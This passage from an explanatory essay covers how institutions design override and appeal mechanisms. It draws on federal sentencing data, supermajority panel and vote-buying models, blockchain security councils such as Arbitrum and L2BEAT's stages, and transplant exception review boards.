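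Reviewers may apply the same standard differently. In fiscal year 2025 the appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, reversed in 14.2% of defendants' sentencing appeals. The Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, reversed in 2.8%. Their cases may differ, so an institution with several reviewers should test for consistency by occasionally giving them the same file and comparing the results, as the 1974 study did with judges.

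### Written reasons

A reviewer needs to know why the official didn't follow the rule. Federal judges record their reasons on a standard statement-of-reasons form, with one part for departures and another for variances. Within 30 days of the judgment, the court must send the form to the Commission with the charges, any plea agreement and the report on the defendant's background. The Commission can then track how often judges sentence above or below the guideline range and who supported those sentences.

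Courts submitted the form in about 98% of cases in fiscal year 2025. The Western District of Texas handled 16% of the cases but accounted for 1,128 of the 1,424 missing forms. An overall compliance rate can hide an office that often fails to explain its decisions, so a reviewer should check each office separately.

The Commission's categories have a similar weakness. If a judge goes below the range without a stated reason or the prosecutor's support, the Commission counts the case as a variance, along with those the judge explained. An institution should count unexplained overrides separately or, preferably, have its software block an override until the official completes a form giving the rule's result, the new result, the ground, the evidence and the name of anyone who requested the change. Officials should complete the form when they make the decision, because they can tailor a later explanation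 to the appeal.

### Help for people who would not otherwise appeal

Appeals come mostly from people with a lot at stake. In fiscal year 2025, the average sentence among defendants whose appeals the courts decided was 161 months, compared with 47 months for everyone sentenced that year. Immigration cases made up 38% of sentences but only 8% of appeals. Half of the people in those cases received five months or less, so many would have finished their sentences before a court could rule. An institution that learns about its errors only through appeals will learn little about mistakes that harm each person only slightly, even if those mistakes are common.

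Federal courts appoint lawyers for defendants who can't afford one, which removes one obstacle to appealing, but a lawyer can do little for a client who has waived the right to appeal. Klepper (2026) writes in *SCOTUS Gives More Room for Advocacy in Appeal-Waiver Cases* that no issue comes up more often for appointed appeal lawyers in the Fourth Circuit, or leads to more *Anders* briefs, than the scope of appeal waivers. In an *Anders* brief, the lawyer tells the court that there is nothing worth arguing.

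For small cases, where a lawyer would cost too much, an institution can send each person a one-page account of the inputs and the result, in a language they read, with a box to tick beside any fact they dispute. If the decision has short-term effects, a paper review should follow within days. The institution should also promise that an appeal can't make the person's position worse, unless the reviewer finds that they lied.

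Correcting a calculation error should not require an appeal. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) found calculation errors in 10% of the recommended sentences on Maryland's guideline worksheets. Even a 1% error rate in the federal system would have produced about 670 wrong ranges in fiscal year 2025. Appeals courts reversed 269 sentences in whole or in part on defendants' appeals that year, for errors of every kind. Software can recalculate each result from the recorded facts before the decision takes effect and send any mismatch to both sides, which would leave appeals for disputes about the facts and the grounds.

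## Requiring a panel or a supermajority

If a single reviewer decides an appeal, a payer has to corrupt only one person. A supermajority panel forces the payer to win over several people and prevents one honest member's mistake from deciding the case. Both benefits depend on how independently the members act.

### Seven independent reviewers

Suppose each of seven reviewers has a 10% chance of being corruptible, meaning willing to sell a vote at a price the payer can afford. If four votes are enough for an override, the chance that the panel contains at least four corruptible members is

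35(0.1)⁴(0.9)³ + 21(0.1)⁵(0.9)² + 7(0.1)⁶(0.9) + (0.1)⁷ ≈ 0.0027.

If each reviewer also has an 80% chance of spotting a real error, the same kind of sum gives the share of errors that the panel corrects.

| Votes needed | Chance that enough members are corruptible | Real errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 97% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 85% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 58% |
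| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 21% |

Requiring four of seven reviewers instead of one corrects more errors and prevents more improper exceptions. Each vote required beyond four prevents slightly more improper exceptions but leaves a growing number of errors uncorrected. An agency with 40 errors and 60 improper requests a year would correct about 39 errors with four of seven and 34 with five of seven. The higher threshold would prevent roughly one more improper exception every six or seven years, so it is worthwhile only if an improper exception does about 30 times as much harm as an uncorrected error. That could be true where one bad override can empty a fund, but it is unlikely for a repair contract.

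A panel also protects against honest mistakes. If the agency's reviewers looked at all 1,000 of its decisions and each wrongly saw an error in 10% of the correct ones, a single reviewer would fix 32 of the 40 errors but overturn 96 correct decisions. The agency would be worse off than with no review. Requiring four of seven reviewers to agree would fix about 39 errors and overturn fewer than three correct decisions.

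### When the members are not independent

If there is also a 2% chance that one patron controls the whole panel, such as a minister who appoints all seven members, the chance of a corrupt override rises from 0.27% to 2.27% with four of seven, and from 0.018% to 2.02% with five of seven. The higher threshold then removes only about a tenth of the risk and still gives up 11 percentage points of corrections. Halving the patron's chance of control to 1% would reduce the risk much more, to 1.27% with four of seven.

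A designer should ask who appoints, pays and promotes each panel member before debating the voting threshold. If all seven members worked for AKSHI, the Albanian agency that reports to the prime minister, they would answer to the same boss, so requiring more of their votes might add little protection.

Panel members can also make the same mistakes. If the file contains no evidence of one error in ten, nobody on the panel will catch those errors. Suppose each reviewer still catches 80% of all errors, because they do better on the rest. Requiring four of seven votes to override then corrects 90% of errors, instead of the 97% it would correct if members' mistakes were independent. Giving some members access to the original records would help more than adding members who read the same file.

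Some members may not read the file. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, model a committee in which learning whether a proposal is good takes effort, and only one member does it while the others rely on that member. They conclude that uninformed members can still be useful, because anyone trying to buy the decision has to bribe them too. But that requires each of them to hold a real veto. If six members copy the seventh, the panel is as easy to corrupt as one reviewer and corrects no more errors. Asking members to record a view before they see anyone else's would make copying harder.

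### Buying a block

Raising the vote threshold increases the number of votes someone must buy to obtain an override, but reduces the number needed to block one. Someone who profits from the rule's error, such as a bidder who won a contract because of a typing mistake, needs only enough votes to prevent the correction.

| Votes needed to override | Members who can block | Chance that enough members are corruptible to block |
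|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 52% |

The payer may not need to buy enough members to block an override outright, because some honest members will miss the error anyway. If an override requires five of seven votes and two members are bought, the other five must all agree, which they do only 33% of the time. If it requires four votes, the panel would still correct 74% of errors after losing two members. A bought block is also harder to detect than a bought override, because refusing to override looks more innocent than granting a favour.

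### How to buy a committee for almost nothing

So far the payer has had to buy each vote. In the repair example from the first section, a contractor who stands to gain $3,000 would lose money by paying four bribes of $1,500. Dal Bó (2004) showed in *Bribing Voters* that a cleverer offer can remove this protection.

In his example, a developer wants to build on land that three neighbours own together. All three oppose the sale, and two votes would approve it. To put figures on the story, suppose the sale would cost each neighbour $10,000. The developer promises each of them $1 for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour can reason as follows:

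1. If both of the others vote no, the sale fails whatever I do. Voting yes earns me $1.
2. If both of the others vote yes, the sale goes through whatever I do. I lose $10,000 either way, and voting yes earns me $1.
3. If they split, my yes vote approves the sale and costs me $10,000, but the developer pays me $10,001. I am again $1 better off.

All three vote yes. Since the proposal has one more vote than it needs, no single vote changes the outcome. The developer pays $3 in total for a decision that costs the neighbours $30,000. Even if they discuss the offer beforehand, they can still all vote yes, because each gains by breaking any informal promise to vote no. A sole owner would have demanded at least $10,000.

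The trick works for a committee of any size and any threshold short of unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the developer must compensate everyone in full. A supermajority can have the same effect if some members can't be bribed. If two members of a seven-member panel can't be bribed and five votes are required, the payer needs all five of the others, so each of them is decisive. If only four votes are required, the payer has one to spare and the cheap offer works. This is a better argument for requiring five of seven votes than the binomial table.

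Dal Bó also considers letting members switch to unanimity by secret vote after hearing the offers. Capture then always costs something. But if any one member can force the switch, every member has a veto, and the panel may never correct anything.

The price is near zero only under strong assumptions. Members must believe that the payer would hand over $10,000 if a vote proved decisive, although no court would enforce the promise. The payer must see how everyone voted. Members must also care only about the money and the outcome, because someone who would be ashamed to vote yes, or would lose a job for it, would demand compensation even if the vote changed nothing.

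A simpler offer can exploit the same weakness. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024), the payer promises a fixed sum for a yes vote, however the others vote. Each of three members would lose between nothing and some maximum if the proposal passed, and only that member knows how much. Let the maximum again be $10,000.

If the payer bribes just two members, both votes are needed, so each bribe must cover the full $10,000 to be sure of success. If the payer bribes all three, a member's vote decides the result only when exactly one of the others votes yes. Suppose members vote yes whenever their loss is below a share *v* of the maximum. The vote is then decisive with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*), and a member right at the cut-off expects to lose

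*v* · 2*v*(1 − *v*)

of the maximum by voting yes. This expression peaks at 8/27, when *v* is 2/3. A bribe just above $2,963 therefore wins every vote, and three of them cost about $8,900 instead of $20,000.

In the model, when all bribes are equal, the cheapest plan is to bribe at least 1.5 times as many members as the threshold requires, up to the whole committee. For a five-of-seven panel, that means all seven. Raising the threshold above half makes capture more expensive, but doubling both the committee's size and the threshold less than doubles the cost. Bribing so many people is risky because any of them could report the offer. Panel members should have a safe way to do so outside the office that appointed them.

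### Secret or public votes

If ballots are secret, the developer can't see how each neighbour voted and so can't reward individual votes. The developer can only promise to pay if the sale goes through, and must then offer two neighbours slightly more than $10,000 each, which raises the total price from $3 to more than $20,000.

Public votes have the advantage that voters or employers can punish a member who supports a bad decision. In Dal Bó's model of a three-member committee, a public vote is as expensive to corrupt as a secret one only if losing the position would hurt a member at least twice as much as the bad decision itself. Above that point, public votes have the further benefit of showing which members to remove. Legislators with attentive constituents may have that much to lose, but a part-time reviewer unknown outside the agency probably doesn't.

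The best-known experiment with secrecy gave no sign that it helped and only weak evidence that it did harm. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five figure skating judges allegedly agreed to place a Russian pair first in return for high marks from the Russian judge in other events. The sport's governing body then stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. Zitzewitz's *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* measured how much skaters gained from having a judge of their own nationality on the panel, which captures both national bias and traded votes. This advantage grew slightly after the reform, by about 20% according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, but the increase was not statistically significant.

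Skating judges trade favours with each other, whereas Dal Bó's payer is an outsider. Judges who meet at every competition may not need published marks to know who kept a promise, and secrecy mainly hid the marks from journalists and researchers who might have exposed the trade. Dal Bó similarly argues that public voting is strictly better if an outside payer has a spy on the committee.

Vote buying by outsiders is a serious problem in the governance of blockchain projects, where people vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) describes a vote-buying market worth more than $250 million around one project, Curve. On the Arbitrum network, a service called LobbyFi controls 8% to 14% of the votes on major proposals. Buyers need proof that sellers voted as agreed, and they can get it when votes are published.

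Published vote totals can reveal individual ballots even when the ballots themselves are hidden. If one voter has a weight of 1.2 and everyone else has a weight of 1, a total of 2,510.2 against the proposal shows that this voter opposed it. Breckenridge and colleagues propose adding random noise to the published totals while always announcing the correct winner. In votes where at least five people would have had to change sides to alter the result, the noise made bribery about four times as expensive. It helped much less where a few large holders dominated.

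On a small panel with equal votes, a published tally of seven to nil reveals how every member voted. Where the main danger is outsiders buying votes, the panel should announce its decision and reasons without the tally, and give the individual votes to an inspector who can investigate members. Name-Correa and Yildirim suggest two further protections. One is to make members justify each favourable vote in a demanding written report, which raises the smallest bribe they will accept. The other is to hide who sits on the panel. If an agency secretly picks one reviewer from a pool of 50, someone who bribes one person in the pool has a 2% chance of reaching the reviewer. An agency that also hides the panel's size may be tempted to save money by appointing only one member, so when the pool is small, Name-Correa and Yildirim recommend publishing the size but not the names.

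Keeping members' names secret also protects them from threats. In the same model, a payer prefers threats to bribes because a successful threat costs nothing.

### Councils that can overrule a blockchain's code

A rollup is a network that processes transactions off the Ethereum blockchain and posts the results to it. Software called a proof system checks those results before anyone can withdraw money based on them.

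The proof system is a committed rule, but a bug in it could let a thief take everything on the network. Many rollups therefore have a security council, whose members hold cryptographic keys and can replace the code if enough of them sign. L2BEAT, an organisation that monitors rollups, rates how far each one has limited this power. At Stage 0 a small group has full control, and at Stage 2 the code does. Stage 1 lies between them, and L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets these conditions for its councils:

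- The council has at least eight members, and 75% of them must agree.
- Members should come from different companies and jurisdictions. If one organisation holds several keys, L2BEAT counts them as one.
- The council publishes its members' names or pseudonyms.

Enough members to block a decision must also come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup. With eight members and a threshold of six, at least three must be outsiders.

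At Stage 2 the council may act only on errors that the software can demonstrate, such as two independent proof systems giving different answers. The council can then choose between those answers but can't substitute a third. Optimism's *The endgame for decentralization in the OP ecosystem is Stage 2* cites the principle that if the code has no bugs, no group may override it, even unanimously. This reduces the closed list of grounds from the third section to a single ground, and software checks whether it applies.

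Base, the rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has a council under this standard. The council has 12 members, both organisations and individuals, and nine must approve any change to Base's code. Coinbase is one member, and the other 11 are formally independent, with signers in countries including Japan, Brazil, Portugal and Canada. Members serve staggered terms, disclose conflicts of interest and regularly sign a test message to prove that they still have their keys.

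The council meets the standard, but by Base's own descriptions, most of its 11 members build products on the network, serve its developers, or used to work on it or for Coinbase. Nothing suggests that any of them has acted improperly, and people who know the system are better at judging a change to it. But companies that depend on Base for their customers may find it hard to refuse its requests. L2BEAT's rule about keys covers common ownership but not this kind of dependence.

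### When a council is safer than the code

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has worked out when each stage is the safest choice. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, assumes that each council member independently has a 10% chance of being "broken". A broken member both signs what they shouldn't and fails to sign what they should. If *r* is the chance that the proof system fails, the chances of disaster are:

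- **Stage 0**, where four of seven members can overrule the code: 0.27%, whatever the quality of the code.
- **Stage 1**, where six of eight can overrule it: 0.0381*r* + 0.0000234. The first term covers a failed proof system that the council can't correct because at least three members are broken. The second covers six or more broken members forcing through a false result.
- **Stage 2**, where the code decides alone: *r*.

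If the proof system has a 1% chance of failing, the risk is 0.27% at Stage 0, 0.04% at Stage 1 and 1% at Stage 2. Setting the formulas equal shows where the safest choice changes. The simple-majority council is safest if the code has more than a 7.1% chance of failing, the code alone is safest if that chance is below about 1 in 41,000, and the six-of-eight council is safest in between.

This seems to strongly support supermajority councils, though the lower end of that range depends heavily on the members' independence. If there is a 2% chance that someone controls the whole council, the code is safer on its own once its chance of failure falls below about 1 in 48. Buterin acknowledges that members could collude or be coerced or hacked together, and argues that this makes Stages 1 and 2 look better relative to Stage 0. He also warns against rushing to Stage 2, especially if the work takes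 time away from making the proof system more reliable.

The calculation also applies to other institutions, such as an agency that estimates *r* by re-examining past decisions, as the third section described. Most administrative rules fail far more often than 1 in 48 times, so they still need someone who can correct them. But a mistaken benefit decision harms one household, whereas a failed proof system may lose everyone's money at once.

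### What happens if the council does nothing

A high threshold protects the rule only if the rule stays in force when the panel can't agree. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes a rollup, OP Mainnet, where this was not so. The foundation behind it could switch off the public proof system in an emergency and post results itself, as it did when bugs appeared in August 2024. Ten of the council's 13 members could reverse a false result within seven days. A dishonest foundation could therefore have taken all the money in four steps:

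1. Switch to the emergency mode.
2. Bribe four council members to do nothing.
3. Post a false result.
4. Wait seven days.

Requiring all 13 members to agree would have made this easier, because bribing one member would have been enough. L2BEAT responded by tightening Stage 1. Except through a bug, it must now take at least 75% of the council to push through a false withdrawal or block a real one indefinitely.

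Rollups have met this condition by keeping a high threshold for departing from the rule but letting a minority of the council restore normal operation. On Scroll, for example, a small group can pause the network in an emergency, and a minority of the council can restart it. On Kinto, any one of eight members could challenge a false result.

This arrangement still relies on someone acting when needed. At Starknet, three of 12 council members can in principle take over if the normal operator censors users or stops working. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* doubts that they could run the necessary equipment in time, and notes that nobody has specified how a censored user would contact them. It proposes that the guarantees hold even if the council never acts again. A critic replied that this belongs in Stage 2, because it replaces trust in an honest council with a requirement that the system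 work without one.

An ordinary agency could most simply let any two members of a seven-member panel cancel a temporary suspension of the rule, or make the suspension expire automatically. Only a lasting exception would have to meet the panel's full threshold.

### Arbitrum freezes $71 million

In April 2026 a thief stole about $292 million in an attack on Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project, and part of the money reached Arbitrum. On 21 April Arbitrum's security council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million, roughly a quarter of the amount stolen.

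Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved the thief's ether in a single operation. The council replaced a contract on Ethereum with a version that could send transactions in another user's name, used it to move the ether to an address from which only a later decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it, and then restored the original contract. According to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, the council acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity.

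Most replies on Arbitrum's forum welcomed the result, which shows that nine of 12 people can agree quickly enough to recover stolen money. But a forum member traced the attack to the infrastructure of a bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, rather than to a fault in Arbitrum. If so, Arbitrum's code had worked as designed. The council overrode it because of who owned the money, which the code couldn't take into account. A Stage 2 council would not have had the power to do that.

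In several replies, people asked when the council would do this again. It had published no criteria for seizing funds, and the same technique could impersonate any user. Victims of later thefts, police forces and parties to commercial disputes now know that nine signatures can move someone's money. They have a reason to lobby the council that they may not have had before April, which is the effect on expectations that Kydland and Prescott described. A published list of grounds for seizing funds would have limited this effect. For example, the council could have promised to act only on stolen funds that an independent investigator had traced.

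Leaving the release to a separate vote was a sensible limit on the council, which could freeze the money but not decide who would get it. But the voters are token holders, and LobbyFi already sells votes on major Arbitrum proposals. Splitting a decision between two bodies gives less protection if people can buy votes in one of them.

Another way to limit a council is to give it fewer powers that it could sell. The ENS's *Security Council* page describes a council at the Ethereum Name Service, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses. The council can cancel a proposal that voters have approved if it would benefit only an attacker, but it can't propose or change anything. Its power was also temporary from the start, since anyone could permanently switch it off beginning in July 2026, two years after deployment.

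### Liver transplants outside the criteria

Doctors use panels for a different purpose, to consider exceptions for individual patients. In the United Kingdom, a patient normally has to meet national criteria to join the waiting list for a liver, but a hospital can appeal to a national panel on behalf of a patient who does not. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews every appeal from 2011 to 2020.

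Each of the country's seven liver transplant centres has one vote, and an adult's appeal normally needs four. The submitting centre may not vote, so four of the other six must approve. The panel applies a stated standard, such as whether the patient has a better than 50% chance of living five years after the transplant with an acceptable quality of life, and a more than 9% risk of dying within a year without one. A non-voting chair checks each appeal before it goes to the centres.

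The panel received 149 appeals and approved 128, or 85.9%. It declined 19, and hospitals withdrew two. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 98% of those were alive after one year and 90% after five. National survival rates for routine first transplants are about 95% and 83%. The panel approved all ten appeals for children. Nine of the children received a liver, and three of them later died.

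The results make it unlikely that the panel was giving livers to patients with no real chance of survival, but they do not show that its patients did better than the people who met the criteria and would otherwise have received those livers. The transplanted adults had a median age of only 39, and the study has no matched comparison group. The survival figures also exclude the 23 approved adults who never received a transplant, ten of whom became too ill for one.

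Two details weaken the threshold. If the centres reach no consensus on a non-urgent case within seven days, the chair may decide alone. For the most urgent cases, the appeal also succeeds if no more than two centres object, so a centre that doesn't respond can help the patient. The panel approved 93% of the most urgent adult appeals and 80% of the others. Hakeem and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict definition of urgency and the near-certainty of death without a transplant, but the more generous voting rule could also have contributed.

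### Good screening or deference to colleagues

A high approval rate may mean that hospitals submit only strong cases or that panel members are reluctant to refuse a colleague, and either can produce the same rate. Suppose a panel approves 97% of deserving requests. If 88% of requests are deserving and the panel approves 5% of the rest, its overall approval rate is 86%. If only half are deserving and it approves 75% of the rest, the rate is also 86%.

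Hakeem and colleagues favour the first explanation, and the small number of appeals supports them. The seven centres submitted about two each per year, so they evidently did not appeal every time a patient fell short. The refusals also followed a medical pattern, since 12 of the 19 patients the panel declined had cancer, often with a high risk of recurrence. But the same seven centres judge each other's patients year after year, so a centre might approve others' appeals in the hope that they will approve its own. The study was not designed to detect this.

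The American board that reviews exception requests for children awaiting heart transplants is a better test, because it has guidance on which requests deserve approval. In *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board*, Harris, Bearl and Wright (2025) examined 591 requests from June 2021 to January 2023. The board approved 91% of them, although only 55% followed the guidance.

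| Urgency requested | Approved when the request followed the guidance | Approved when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Status 1A (most urgent) | 97% | 62% |
| Status 1B | 98% | 95% |

Whether a request followed the guidance clearly affected the board's decisions for the most urgent status, 1A, but made almost no difference for the next one down, 1B. Some of the 1B requests outside the guidance may have been reasonable, because that guidance is thin and doesn't cover two common forms of heart muscle disease. Still, the board approved 95% of them, so it was barely filtering them. Harris and colleagues also cite research showing that differences between hospitals in the use of 1A exceptions shrank after the national board began work, while regional differences persisted for 1B.

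Exceptions are now a routine way onto this list. About 35% of the children waiting for a heart in the study period held their status through an exception. The doctors recommend adding to the standard criteria the groups whose requests almost always succeed, and Hakeem and colleagues suggest the same for some liver conditions. This would leave the board fewer cases and help children whose hospitals have less experience writing requests.

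The US National Liver Review Board replaced the separate regional boards that reviewed requests from adults and children for extra priority for a liver. Hakeem and colleagues cite a two-year monitoring report that found faster decisions after the change, and similar outcomes on the waiting list for patients with and without exceptions. This is reassuring, since patients given too much priority should die on the list less often than the rest. The US board can also send a case to reviewers with no local ties to the hospital, which the British panel can't do because the country has only seven centres.

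An institution can test whether its panel defers to colleagues by including a few old or invented cases that fail the standard, without telling members which ones they are. If the panel approves most of them, good applications explain little of its high approval rate. It can test for favouritism by removing the applicant's name and institution from half of the real files. Without favouritism, approval rates should be the same in both halves. The panel should also record how often anyone dissents, because members who have voted together on every case for years may agree about the evidence, or most of them may have stopped reading it.

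## Delaying overrides and handling emergencies

A panel can prevent an improper exception only if it votes before the exception takes effect. A mandatory delay leaves time for that vote. During the delay, a rival can also object, an auditor can read the file, and people whom the override would harm can sometimes leave.

A wait also makes urgent favours less valuable. Suppose an importer would gain $3,000 if an inspector released a cargo of fruit today, and the gain falls by $500 a day as the fruit ripens. If the bribe and the expected penalty total $1,500, the bribe is worth paying today but not after a three-day wait. But if customs holds an honest importer's fruit by mistake, that importer also loses $1,500 over the three days. If a favour keeps its value, the wait helps only if someone uses the time to check the override.

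### Hearts transplanted before the review

The US system for allocating hearts to adults has no such wait. Since October 2018 it has ranked patients in six statuses, with status 1 the most urgent. Most patients reach the top statuses through test results that show their heart is failing to supply the body. For a patient who doesn't meet the criteria, the hospital can request an exception on the ground that the case is just as urgent:

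1. The hospital submits the request, and the patient gets the higher status immediately.
2. A regional review board receives the request and decides by majority vote.
3. If the board approves, the patient keeps the status until it expires, which takes seven days for status 1. The hospital can ask for an extension, which also takes effect at once.
4. If the board refuses, the hospital can appeal, and the patient keeps the higher status during the appeal.

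*High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,714 exception requests for 11,508 heart transplant candidates between October 2018 and May 2025. Review boards approved 96.9% of the requests. Requests took a median of three days to reach the board, and 3,007 patients (26.1%) received a heart before the board received their request. The registry doesn't record when boards voted. If they voted three days after receiving a request, about 43% of the patients had their transplant before the decision.

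Of the 913 patients who had at least one request refused, 174 (19%) had already received a heart by the time the board refused it. If refused requests stand in for improper ones, even a board that recognised every improper request would have kept only about 81% of the commitment, because 19% of these patients received a heart before the board reviewed their requests.

Many of the 174 had gained a lot of priority. The researchers estimate that 43 of the 86 who received a heart at status 2 would otherwise have been at status 4, and 24 at status 6. Some may have deserved a higher status than estimated, since a hospital that knew of the refusal earlier might have run new tests and found that the patient met the criteria.

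For 163 of the 174, Ahn and colleagues could also reconstruct the list of candidates for the heart. Without the exceptions, 11,374 other candidates could have received an offer first, or about 70 for each heart. This estimate is cautious because it assumes each of the 163 would have ranked first among candidates with the same ordinary status. Because each heart can go to only one person, most of the 11,374 lost a place in the queue rather than a transplant. Within six weeks, 34% of the 11,374 had received a heart and 1.4% had died or become too ill for one.

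The hospitals seem to have risked little by making these requests. US policy requires a report to a national committee when a hospital transplants a patient whose request the board refused, but no public data show whether anyone investigated the 174 cases. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the allocation rules, and in August 2025 members of its heart committee complained about the growing number of requests, their apparent misuse and the lack of consequences for it (OPTN, 2025).

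### Whether the review could come first

The reasons for acting first are not well known. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the aim may have been to protect patients who could die while a board deliberated. This would be a good reason to act first if exception patients were especially likely to die within days, but earlier studies they cite found lower waiting-list death rates among patients with exceptions than among those who met the standard criteria. Exception patients don't wait longer for a heart, either. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that they received transplants at the same rate as others with the same status at statuses 1 and 2, and at 1.8 times the rate at status 4.

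Before the boards had received the requests, 124 of the 11,508 patients (1.1%) died or became too ill for a transplant. That figure slightly understates the danger of waiting, because a quarter of the patients had already received a new heart and left the list. If they had stayed and faced the same risk as the rest, it would have been about 1.5%. If 1.5% of patients die or become too ill in three days, an eight-hour review would reduce that to about one in 600. An immediate upgrade would save only those patients for whom a suitable heart arrived within the eight hours.

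Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across eight European countries, already works to such a limit. Its international high-urgency status for heart patients takes effect only after review. *Urgency-Allokation bei Herztransplantationen und die Rolle von Eurotransplant* (Zuckermann, 2017) describes the procedure. The hospital submits a fixed set of data, including heart measurements no more than five days old. Three independent, blinded experts, on call for a week, decide by majority and must answer within six to eight hours. They accepted 80% of requests. A hospital may object to a refusal once, and the second decision is final.

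Britain also reviews heart exceptions before they take effect. *CTAG-Hearts Adjudication Panel Terms of Reference Review*, by Dalzell, Simmonds and colleagues, limits the review to 24 hours, or longer for complex cases, and gives the hospital that makes the request no vote. From 2022 to 2024 the panel approved 116 of 139 appeals (83%), according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Adjudication Panel Referrals 1 January 2022*. It approved only five of the nine requests to put an adult on the super-urgent list. Four children got onto that list without the panel's approval, so an institution that wants review to come first should have its software block any registration that hasn't been approved.

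The lower approval rates in Europe might mean that reviewers refuse more readily when the patient doesn't yet have the status, but the criteria differ too much for a firm comparison. American liver allocation is a closer comparison because the national liver board also reviews requests in advance. Ahn and colleagues report that approval rates fell significantly after the board took over in 2019, with no effect on deaths on the waiting list.

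Workload is a more serious obstacle. The registry study's total averages about 14 requests a day, so three reviewers per request would mean about 40 readings a day across the country. The committee's own count is much higher, at 800 to 3,900 forms a month, most of them for exceptions (OPTN, 2025). The top of that range would mean almost 400 readings a day. Committee members discussed letting simple, well-defined requests skip the boards, which would leave more time for the others.

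In September 2025 the committee chose exception reform as one of its next two projects. The options included advance review and a hybrid. The agenda in OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025) shows that the committee was still planning the project in December. According to OPTN (2026), by February 2026 the network was convening committees only for urgent safety and operational matters.

An approved patient need not lose a place in the queue because of advance review. Waiting time at the higher status could count from the hour of the request if the board approves it, and not at all if the board refuses. An approved patient would then miss only the hearts that became available during the few hours of review.

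### Time to leave

Blockchain rollups use delays for another purpose. Whoever can replace a rollup's code can take the money on it, so many rollups delay code changes before they take effect. Meanwhile, users who distrust a change can withdraw their money under the old code, without having to persuade a reviewer or prove that anything is wrong.

The exit window is the time users actually have to get out. At Stage 1, L2BEAT requires a window of at least seven days for changes from anyone other than the security council. At Stage 2, users must have at least 30 days to escape an unwanted change, even one that token holders voted for. The council may bypass this wait only to fix a bug that the software itself has detected.

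The exit window, the time users have to withdraw before a change takes effect, can be much shorter than the official delay. On Arbitrum, some changes had to pass through waits of three, seven and three days, 13 in all, but ArbitrumDAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) put the exit window at two days. Users might need one day of the first wait to force a withdrawal through Ethereum if the network's operator ignored them. The seven-day wait gave them no extra time because it was a challenge period that withdrawals also had to pass. According to the proposal, lengthening the last wait would have little benefit because attackers could delay the proof system.

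A power to pause the network shortens the window further. If someone can stop withdrawals for five days, a seven-day window leaves users two days to withdraw. L2BEAT therefore wants rollups to account for the longest possible pause when they set the delay.

### Fewer votes for a longer wait

Until 2024, nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's security council could change the code at once, or seven could change it after the 13-day delay. The lower threshold was meant to make routine changes easier to approve, and the delay was meant to leave time to catch bad ones.

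The trade-off is clear if, as in the previous section, each member independently has a 10% chance of being corruptible and an 80% chance of recognising a real error.

| Route | Chance that enough members are corruptible | Real errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12, at once | about 1 in 6 million | 79% |
| 7 of 12, after a delay | about 1 in 20,000 | 98% |

The slower route corrects more errors but is about 300 times as easy to corrupt. To make up the difference, people would have to notice and stop all but about one in 300 corrupt changes during the wait. They might manage that if every change were public and many experts read it.

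On Arbitrum, however, the people who were supposed to stop a bad change were the same 12 council members who could approve it. If seven of them had agreed on it, only five remained, and the council needed nine votes to intervene. Users were therefore protected only by the seven-vote threshold and a two-day exit window. Token holders could have lengthened the first wait from three days to eight, which would have given users the full seven days to leave. They instead kept the existing delay and raised the slow route's threshold to nine votes, the same number needed to intervene, with 188.6 million votes in favour and about 77,000 against.

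ZKsync, another rollup project, varies the delay according to which of two groups approves a change. In the version that OpenZeppelin (2024) audited, a change that token holders have approved can go ahead a day after six of the 12 security council members agree. If the council doesn't approve it, five of eight "guardians" can still do so, but the change then waits 30 days. Any two guardians can also extend an earlier review period from three days to seven. The option to extend a review is useful for other institutions because it keeps the wait short in most cases and lengthens it only for doubtful ones.

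### An emergency route that defeated the delay

An emergency route that shortens a delay also weakens the protection the delay provides. Beanstalk, a blockchain project with a currency designed to track the US dollar, normally gave token holders about a week to vote on a proposal, but in an emergency a two-thirds majority could carry one out after one day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds, waited a day, briefly borrowed enough voting power to reach two-thirds, and carried out the proposal. The project lost about $180 million.

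The proposal had been public for a day before the decisive vote, but it had little support during that time and gave observers little reason for alarm. Once the attacker had the votes, no time remained for anyone to object or leave. A delay between the vote and the transfer would have given people that time. Counting only votes that people held before the proposal appeared would have made the borrowed votes useless.

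Nobody had to show that there was an emergency, either. The higher threshold was the only test, and the attacker found a cheap way to meet it. An institution should require evidence of the emergency itself, such as a failed software check or an official notice of a shortage, and have someone other than the requester confirm it.

### Emergency powers that run out

Some harms can't wait for a full review. In such cases, the safest emergency power pauses the system briefly without deciding who benefits. ZKsync's council can freeze the network for up to 12 hours with a low vote threshold that it sets in advance, or for up to seven days with the votes of nine of its 12 members. When the time is up, anyone can end the freeze. Replacing the code immediately requires much broader agreement, from nine council members, five guardians and the project's foundation.

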